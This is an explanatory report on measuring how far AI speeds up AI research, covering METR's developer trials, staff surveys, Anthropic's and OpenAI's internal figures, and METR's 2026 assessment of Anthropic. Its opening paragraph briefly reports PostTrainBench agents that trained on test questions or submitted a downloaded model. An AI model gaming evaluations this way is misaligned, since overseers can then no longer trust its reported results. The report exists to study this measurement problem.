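AI research is only partly checkable. A small test gives a quick answer, but finding out whether an idea works in the largest models can take months. Automatic scores also fail predictably, because a strong search will find any flaw in the evaluator. Some PostTrainBench agents trained on the test questions or submitted an official assistant model they had downloaded. Chen and colleagues had their agents improve on three to five benchmarks at once, because the methods didn't generalise when the agents worked on just one.

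Better agents therefore need better tests, and Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. Nobody has a good way to measure an evaluation's quality automatically, and METR found no use for the evaluations that models designed.

### Whether gains compound

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, offer a way to describe what compounding would require. They write each step of improvement as

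X(k+1) = I(k) [X(k), Φ(k)].

X is the thing being improved, such as a model or a piece of code, and k is the version number. Φ (phi) is the feedback, such as test scores. I is the "improver", the process that proposes changes, tests them and selects which to keep.

A single gain is one step of this equation. Applying the same improver many times produces repeated gains, as when AlphaEvolve refines a program over many rounds. The ability to make gains grows only if the improver itself gets better, so that I(k+1) achieves more than I(k) from the same starting point. Liu and colleagues point out that a system can keep producing better agents with a fixed method of improvement, so better agents alone don't show that its ability to improve them has grown.

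| Case | What got better | Improver | Did the gain reach the improver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini's training code | Gemini and an evolutionary search | Yes, as 1% less training time |
| Karpathy's agent | A small model's training code | A commercial model | No |
| PostTrainBench | Small open models | Commercial coding agents | No |
| Weak-to-strong research | Methods for training a small model | Claude Opus 4.6 | No clear gain in one trial on Claude Sonnet 4 |
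| TasteVal | Solutions to eight research tasks | The tested model, with Claude Opus 4.8 as programmer | No |

AI systems are getting better at improving other AI systems. Successive Claude models scored 9.9% (Sonnet 4.5), 17.1% (Opus 4.5) and 23.2% (Opus 4.6) on PostTrainBench, given the same ten hours and the same base models, and TasteVal's multipliers rose even faster. But Anthropic built each of those models with its own staff, more chips and an unknown amount of help from earlier models. The scores therefore show that each model is better at this work than the one before it, but not how much of the improvement the earlier model caused. AlphaEvolve clearly caused a 1% reduction in Gemini's training time, but nobody has traced whether that reduction led to a second round of improvement.

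A company could measure how much its current agent's improvements contribute to the next agent, and whether that contribution grows, by building two versions of the next agent with equal staff and compute, one with those improvements and one without. Suppose the current agent can raise a fresh base model's score by 10 points in ten hours. If the next agent raises the same base model's score by 13 points with the improvements and 11 without them, the loop accounts for two of the three extra points. Under the same conditions, the gains are compounding if the loop adds three points in the next generation and more in the one after that, and fading if it adds only one in the next generation.

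Training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive, but researchers could get an early answer from small models. RSI-Dojo generates large numbers of post-training tasks and uses records of agents' work on them to train a model to post-train other models better. Researchers could have such a model post-train its successor, repeat this for several generations with compute held fixed, and compare the gains from each generation.

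## The METR developer trials and the gap between felt and measured speed

AI companies often estimate how much AI speeds up their research by asking their staff. In 2025 METR compared developers' own estimates with logged working times, and found that developers who thought AI had made them faster had become slower. This is a reason to check reported speed-ups against some other measurement, though the result cannot show how much current systems help, because the tools dated from early 2025.

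### Slower with AI, and unaware of it

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task.

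When AI was allowed, developers could choose whether to use it, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They recorded their screens as they worked and logged their own time.

| | Change in time per task when AI is allowed | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.6 |
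| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.6 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.3 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain. At the central values, the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. They misjudged the effect of AI but weren't bad at judging tasks in general, since their forecasts of how long a task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual time.

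The recordings show that developers working with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: over-optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the projects' size, the AI's unreliability, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. Over-optimism could cause a slowdown by itself, because people who think a tool is helping will keep using it even when it slows them down.

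Several of these explanations would not apply to a small new project or unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues expected better AI systems to speed up even these developers.

### When developers would no longer work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and newer AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed (interval −38% to +9%), and the new recruits took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and METR thinks the estimates probably understate the speedup.

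The problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had probably made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

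Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI cuts four of them to 15 minutes each but makes no difference to the rest. AI then reduces the total from ten hours to seven. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no effect.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this explanation. It estimates a 6% speed-up over the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a large benefit. Leaving out such tasks therefore lowers the average, though nobody knows how much AI would have helped with the tasks developers never submitted.

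Time per task also became harder to define, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR (2026) tried to avoid this problem by using 5,305 records of its own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long each piece of work would have taken without AI, and METR divided that by the time people spent. The seven staff members' average ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average. METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds on the real gain, partly because the language model usually estimated longer times than people did for the same work.

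METR's newest design gives every participant AI and varies the model. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using a randomly assigned model, either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

Everyone does the same task with AI, so nobody can hold back the tasks where it helps most. But the result only compares a newer model with an older one and doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. As with TasteVal's compute multiplier, a slightly better result at every point can also look like a large saving of time.

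### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Benchmarks don't rely on developers' perceptions, but they can overstate how useful an agent is. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an agent solves one if its code change passes a set of automated tests. In a March 2026 study, METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, review 296 AI-written changes to three of these projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

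Maintainers don't always agree with earlier decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divides the acceptance rate for AI by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

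The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the problems were small, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average. OpenAI points out that tests can also be too strict and reject code that works, but METR found this for only one of the 27 problems it checked.

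A constant gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions would distort estimates of the pace of progress very little. METR found some evidence that the gap was growing by almost ten percentage points a year. When it looked only at models that were the best of their time, the estimate fell to about four points a year, with a standard error of 12.

The gap also makes the 2025 slowdown a little less surprising. The best models of that time could solve 40–52% of the benchmark's problems on their own, but a developer who has to repair half of the "solved" cases saves much less time than you would expect from the score.

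### Objections to staff surveys

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

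Respondents also put the gain for March 2025 at 1.3. That is close to the gain developers in the first trial believed they had that spring, when they were actually slower. The groups and questions differed, so this doesn't show that the respondents were wrong, but it is a reason to doubt their other answers too.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on a much smaller survey, which asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, accepts the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

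METR's most serious objection to the wording is that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance". Someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so sixteen such answers could not show that the chance was small.

METR also doubts that the employees could judge this accurately. The developers in its 2025 trial misjudged the effect of AI on work they had just finished. Anthropic's employees had to predict what a new model could do with better tools, and METR expects people to be especially bad at this if they have spent little time with the model.

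METR rates its objections to the sample size and the framing as minor. In the survey's title and first line, Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a capability threshold. In a table heading, it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Five people at first gave answers above the lowest option, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but rechecking only the high answers can lower the overall result but not raise it. Anthropic then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although METR noted in its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

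Better answers to this question would still have missed part of the risk, because progress could accelerate greatly before AI can replace a researcher.

METR recommends larger samples, neutral wording, and either an option below 1% or a free choice of percentage. For productivity surveys, it suggests asking about value rather than speed, and prioritizing managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work.

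### From a faster task to faster AI progress

Even an accurately measured speed-up on a task may not speed up AI progress by as much, because part of the gain can be lost at each of several steps in between.

| Level | How a gain can shrink | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | AI saves less time than people think | Randomised trials on tasks fixed in advance |
| Project | Finished code waits for review or needs repairs | Time until working software is released |
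| Researcher | Saved time goes to less valuable work | Value of a month's output, with and without AI |
| Laboratory | Ideas wait for compute to test them | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, alongside staff and compute |
| Capability | Training compute grows no faster, or gains fail in large models | Model performance over time, adjusted for training compute |

The best evidence on projects comes from ordinary software companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but software output didn't rise in proportion. With AI agents, reviews took longer, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

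The speedup researchers measure depends on which tasks they choose. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes, with each document or change taking an hour. AI then doubles the speed of the coding, and the engineer still divides the day equally. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33 times. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speedup of 1.5 times. The gain in value lies somewhere between the two.

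If coding becomes five times as fast, the two figures diverge to 1.67 and 3. Someone who reports being three times as fast may therefore be producing much less than three times the value. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because they take so little time with AI. The gain in value is certain to lie between the two figures only if people know how much AI helps with each task, and the developers in the 2025 trial did not know this.

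Rough numbers for the remaining steps follow from an analysis by Kwa, which starts from Anthropic's report that each contributor was merging eight times as much code. Some of that may just be wordier code. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this comes from ten people and the interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much useful code. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half, Kwa's simplest model gives a labour uplift of

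4.4^0.5 ≈ 2.1.

With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour and no extra compute, research goes 2.1^0.55 ≈ 1.5 times as fast. If research accounts for two thirds of AI progress, the overall acceleration is

2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 ≈ 1.3.

An eightfold increase in code thus makes progress 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's own central estimate of the labour uplift is higher, about 2.5, which would make progress about 1.4 times as fast.

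METR's direct estimate for Anthropic is higher still, at a roughly twofold acceleration, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it applies to well-defined tasks. The calculation leaves out any help AI may give beyond coding, and Anthropic's code output may have kept growing after the second quarter of 2026, when it reported the eightfold figure. Some of the acceleration may also have had causes other than AI. Measuring the models directly avoids relying on what staff believe about their own speed, but attributing the acceleration to AI still requires evidence from the earlier steps.

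## What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how AI contributes to their research. Most of these figures measure volume, such as lines of code or numbers of experiments, or the share of the work that AI does, both of which the companies can calculate from their own records. A few estimate the speedup that an intelligence explosion depends on, meaning how much faster research goes than it would without AI.

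### Anthropic's code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out as a preview in February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its system for tracing authorship has gaps and the remaining lines include code generated by other software. Its leaders put the share at 90% or more when they also count scripts and experimental code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that an October securities filing puts the September share at over 90%. If the filing used a broader count than the May figure, part of the increase comes from the change in definition.

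The amount of code has grown even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021–2025, but 2024 fits better with its account that output per engineer stayed flat until 2024 and rose in 2025.) According to the filing, the figure for the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

That is over five times the previous quarter's figure, but research sped up by much less. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

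One reason is that people find new uses for code when it is easier to produce. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic lists it among the jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, so the fixes did not save anyone four years of work. They made the product more reliable, which probably does little to improve the next model.

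### The 26% of research that Claude leads

Code is only part of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes a broader measure. By that measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's research and development work in August.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured automation in its AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 groups at several levels of detail and used the 378 most detailed groups as task categories. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and separate Claude models then rated the level of automation. Anthropic weighted the categories by staff time to calculate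 an overall share.

The scale comes from Epoch AI, which listed over sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. At level 0, AI plays no part, and at level 5 it works alone. The 26% is work at level 4, "AI leads", where a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while AI does most of the task. No work had reached level 5 by August. 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that over 90% had reached at least level 3, "AI collaborates".

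Sources differ on when the rise began. Both Chinese reports put the share below 1% in February 2026, while Chan and colleagues report that it rose from 1% to 26% between March and August. These figures are consistent if the share was just under 1% in February and about 1% in March. Either way, almost all of the rise took about half a year.

The rise looks steep partly because the measure counts a category only once it passes a cut-off. Suppose 100 equally large categories are spread evenly between "AI collaborates" and "AI leads", and a better model moves each up by a quarter of that range. Then 25 reach "AI leads", and the share that AI leads rises from 0 to 25%, although each kind of work changed only modestly. An equally large improvement just before this one might not have moved the share at all. This is a reason to be wary of forecasts that extend the curve.

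The share of work that Claude leads also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose two tasks each take a team 20 hours a week, and Claude takes over one of them, leaving two hours of supervision. Claude then leads half the work if tasks are weighted by the old hours, but only 2/22, or 9%, if they are weighted by the new ones. Weighting by current staff time therefore understates how much Claude has taken over, while weighting by staff time from before AI leaves out kinds of work that didn't exist then.

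Anthropic also uses Claude to rate Claude's work. A newer version might rate the same work differently, and the separate evaluators may miss the same things Claude does. Anthropic could check for this by having people rate a random sample of the categories. The company calls the measurements a prototype and plans to let outside evaluators verify them.

Even perfect ratings would leave open what level of automation matters. If AI can do a task only when it leads, a share of 26% in Tadepalli's model limits research output to

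(1 − 0.26)^(−1/(1 − 0.61)) ≈ 2.2

times what the human staff would produce alone, where 0.61 is the central value for the elasticity between tasks. If collaborating is enough, a share of 90% raises the limit to 366. The same set of ratings thus supports two very different conclusions.

### Anthropic's tests of execution and judgement

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of the speedup depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training speed.

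Anthropic also tested how well models choose the next step in research. It picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the human's choice. It judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier.

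But these were all moments when the person had chosen badly. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model that won 64% of the first set and 20% of the second would win 42% of an equal mix. Claude could therefore help a researcher who is stuck, but the test doesn't show that research would go better if Claude made all the decisions.

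### OpenAI's September account

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has built an "automated research intern". The system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Several of its figures measure how much staff use AI. By mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they worked less in total than the human staff. These figures don't measure what that labour produces, since an agent may do a week's work in an hour or spend the hour on a failed attempt.

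In August, people who run experiments at OpenAI were each running more of them than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. This rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI's compute also grew a lot, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

The number of chips in use is also a poor measure of the research's value. In August OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments because of their possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on these models fell by 59.2%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Total chip use barely changed, even though researchers had presumably moved to work they considered less important.

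OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Since then, agents have done much more monitoring of training runs and technical troubleshooting. High-level planning is still a minimal part of their output. That alone doesn't prove they are bad at it, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program.

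Some of the best evidence of a real gain, though anecdotal, comes from troubleshooting, where agents removed a delay that had held up experiments. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, and attendance fell during 2026. One team has stopped holding them and spends the time improving its systems.

From January to July, agents also generally succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them, across several groups of tasks sorted by how long a person would need. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which may well be the more open-ended ones. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

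OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures. As automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of the researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Compute may also matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa's simplest model of what this means for research, which gave a labour uplift of about 2.1 after a discount for wordier code, is

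research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

The exponents reflect the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. The median answer among the people Kwa asked was about half. Without the discount, an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The gain is much smaller than eightfold because the other work takes as long as before, and because people use code more freely when it is easy to produce.

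Kwa then varies how easily coding can replace other work. The elasticity σ works as it does for labour and compute, but here it applies to two kinds of work by the same person. If u is the speedup per hour of coding, the labour uplift U is

U = [0.5 × u^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1)),

and code output rises by a factor of

M = u^σ × U^(1−σ).

When M is 8, these equations give almost the same uplift whether the two kinds of work are complements (σ below 1) or substitutes (σ above 1). The last column shows the equations' results for the third-quarter figure of 45.

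| σ | Speedup per hour of coding (M = 8) | Share of time then spent coding | Labour uplift (M = 8) | Labour uplift (M = 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 | 12.2 |

If σ is low, researchers spend less of their time coding, so only a very large speedup could explain the eightfold rise. A smaller speedup is enough if σ is high, because researchers then shift more of their time to coding. The effects on U happen to cancel when M is near 8, but not when it is 45. Applying Redwood Research's formula to the last column gives an overall acceleration of between 1.7 and 3.0. That range includes the roughly twofold acceleration in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but is too wide to confirm that figure.

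The model is based on the assumption that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, so the large amount of code they chose to write must have been worth writing. But people may also write code because it has become more fun, or because colleagues notice it. Much of Anthropic's code also goes into products, where it can be valuable to the company without advancing research. If so, the amount of code is weaker evidence about research than Kwa assumes.

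Kwa accepts that some new code is barely useful but argues that it can't be worthless. If a script would take 25 minutes by hand and one minute with AI, a sensible person writes it with AI only if it is worth at least a minute of other work. The script is therefore worth at least about 4% of what 25 minutes of ordinary coding would achieve.

AI may also write wordier code or speed up routine code more than critical code. Kwa considers a case where the speedup on critical code is only the cube root of the speedup on routine code, for example 3-fold instead of 27-fold. Combined with the wordiness METR measured in its 2025 trial, this lowers the uplift to around 2. Wordiness probably can't explain most of the recent rise, though, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the old level over the next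 two quarters.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, objected to drawing so large a conclusion from a single metric. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Together, these adjustments reduce the eightfold increase in code to about 2.7 times as much useful code, which gives an uplift of only 1.6 in the simplest model. But that model assumes AI helps only with coding, and Claude now also runs and debugs experiments, so Kwa still thinks an uplift above 2 is likely. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they could delete without loss.

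### Why volume and share can rise without speed

| Figure | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: code per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level, then over 45 | Volume |
| OpenAI: agent work per day of human work | 3.1 days | Volume |
| OpenAI: experiments per person running them | Highest since January 2025 | Volume |
| Anthropic: code written by Claude | Over 80%, then over 90% | Share |
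| Anthropic: research work led by Claude | 26% | Share |
| Anthropic: staff estimate of their own output | 4 times | Speed of staff |
| Anthropic: judgement in August 2026 | Less than 2 times | Speed of research |

Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 10 for coding, 20 for deciding what to test and interpreting the results, and 70 for waiting for experiments. If AI takes over the coding and does it instantly, it writes 100% of the code and could write any amount more, but the project still takes 90 days, so research is only about 1.1 times as fast.

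If AI also did the deciding and interpreting instantly, it would be doing all of the staff's work, but the project would still take 70 days, a speedup of 1.4. AI's share of the work, weighted by staff time, would reach 100% without showing this limit, because nobody works during the 70 days of waiting.

Redwood Research similarly argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, engineers there would probably be less than twice as productive. A reader commented on Redwood's blog that the "fraction of work done by AIs" is a fairly useless measure, because AI changes what work a company does.

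### What the companies have to gain

Reporting that AI writes a high share of their code helps both companies sell coding agents and attract investors. Anthropic put its 90% figure in a securities filing, where a false number could have legal consequences. This makes the figure more trustworthy, but it doesn't make it a better measure of research speed.

Anthropic also has a reason to keep its estimates of speed low, since its safety assessments treat a sustained doubling of the overall pace of progress as a warning sign. It has argued that a doubling would require a productivity uplift about ten times what it observes, or around 40-fold given the fourfold gain that staff reported. Redwood Research is very sceptical of this argument and puts the required uplift at about fivefold.

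Bottlenecks may well explain why Anthropic reports very high shares and a modest speedup, but this combination also suits the company. Admissions that bring a company no obvious benefit deserve more weight. OpenAI's figures on human intervention are an example, as is its statement, highlighted by Fortune (2026), that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

Each company also chooses what to measure. Both now use Epoch AI's work, but Anthropic rates categories of staff work while OpenAI sorts its agents' output, so the figures don't show whether OpenAI is ahead of or behind Anthropic's 26%. Common definitions would make the figures comparable, but outsiders would still need the underlying evidence to check them, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

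## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. The first estimate rests mainly on test scores, which outsiders can partly check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for the second estimate.

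### What METR saw and what it could publish

A METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed staff surveys, internal benchmark scores, and data on training compute, headcount and AI usage. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer list from METR that also includes measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of speedups from AI, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

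Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of what it saw but could not describe. Bot Mutiny summarises the table's contents as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

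Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

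### The Epoch Capabilities Index and AECI

Models reach the ceiling of one benchmark after another, so no single test can track progress over several years. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. The underlying formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all of these together from the available scores. It can compare two models that haven't taken the same tests, as long as other models' scores connect the tests they did take.

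On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 would score 50%, one at 155 would score 82%, and one at 170 would score 95%. Both gains are 15 points on the index, but the second raises the benchmark score by less than half as much as the first.

The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so a model that scores 160 is not "twice as capable" as one that scores 80. Growth rates can still be compared. If the index rises by 15 points one year and 29 the next, it rises 1.9 times as fast in the second year, whatever the unit. A comment on the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), points out that a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. Doubling the slope of that line would therefore halve the time it takes for the horizon to double.

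METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, for its main estimate. AECI includes models that Anthropic has not released.

### How much faster, and how much of it is AI

METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Based on dprkay's reading of METR's chart, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which would put the earlier trend at about 15.

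| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The 95% interval assumes the main analysis is the right one. The second row drops that assumption, and its lower end shows hardly any acceleration.

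Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which could make its old pace look slower than it was. The other is that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case its models' scores would be the better guide to real progress.

METR also warns that the old pace may have been unusually slow. If the typical pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, the current pace would be only 1.45 times as fast. But METR also lists reasons the true acceleration could be higher, such as full automation being closer than METR thinks.

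*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged the overall acceleration to be about twofold. This is close to Anthropic's private estimate. The public version of the company's August risk report put the acceleration below twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above twofold plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. The agreement adds little confidence because both estimates depend on Anthropic's data.

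METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that larger training runs do not explain the acceleration, because training compute did not start growing faster. But it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Anthropic's researchers disagreed about those causes. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other ranked it in the top two. A third researcher's "favored interpretation" was a non-AI factor, which Anthropic redacted.

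METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers saw "signs of life". It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

### From a twofold pace to a tenfold labour uplift

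If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates their labour uplift at roughly tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

The argument has three steps. First, progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Since training compute did not speed up, better algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration. If algorithms used to provide two thirds of progress, their own pace x has to satisfy

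2/3 × x + 1/3 = 2,

so x is 2.5. If they provided half, x is 3. Cotra gives this range of 2.5 to 3 and then widens it to 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Second, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute as well as labour. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so that the pace of research grows with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.

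The third step is that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. The uplift therefore has to keep rising to keep progress at twice its old pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, the uplift has to be about ten, though "substantially more or less is plausible".

The size of this last adjustment depends on r and on how long the faster pace has lasted. Suppose algorithms used to become three times as efficient each year and have improved 2.5 times as fast for the past three months. They are then

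3^(0.25 × 1.5) ≈ 1.5

times as efficient as they would have been at the old pace. If r is 1 and the pace of research is proportional to research input, the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much input. With labour's exponent at 0.5, the uplift has to be about 2.3 times as large, or 14 instead of 6.3. The table repeats the calculation for longer periods and for an r of 2.1, which follows from the faster estimate of software progress.

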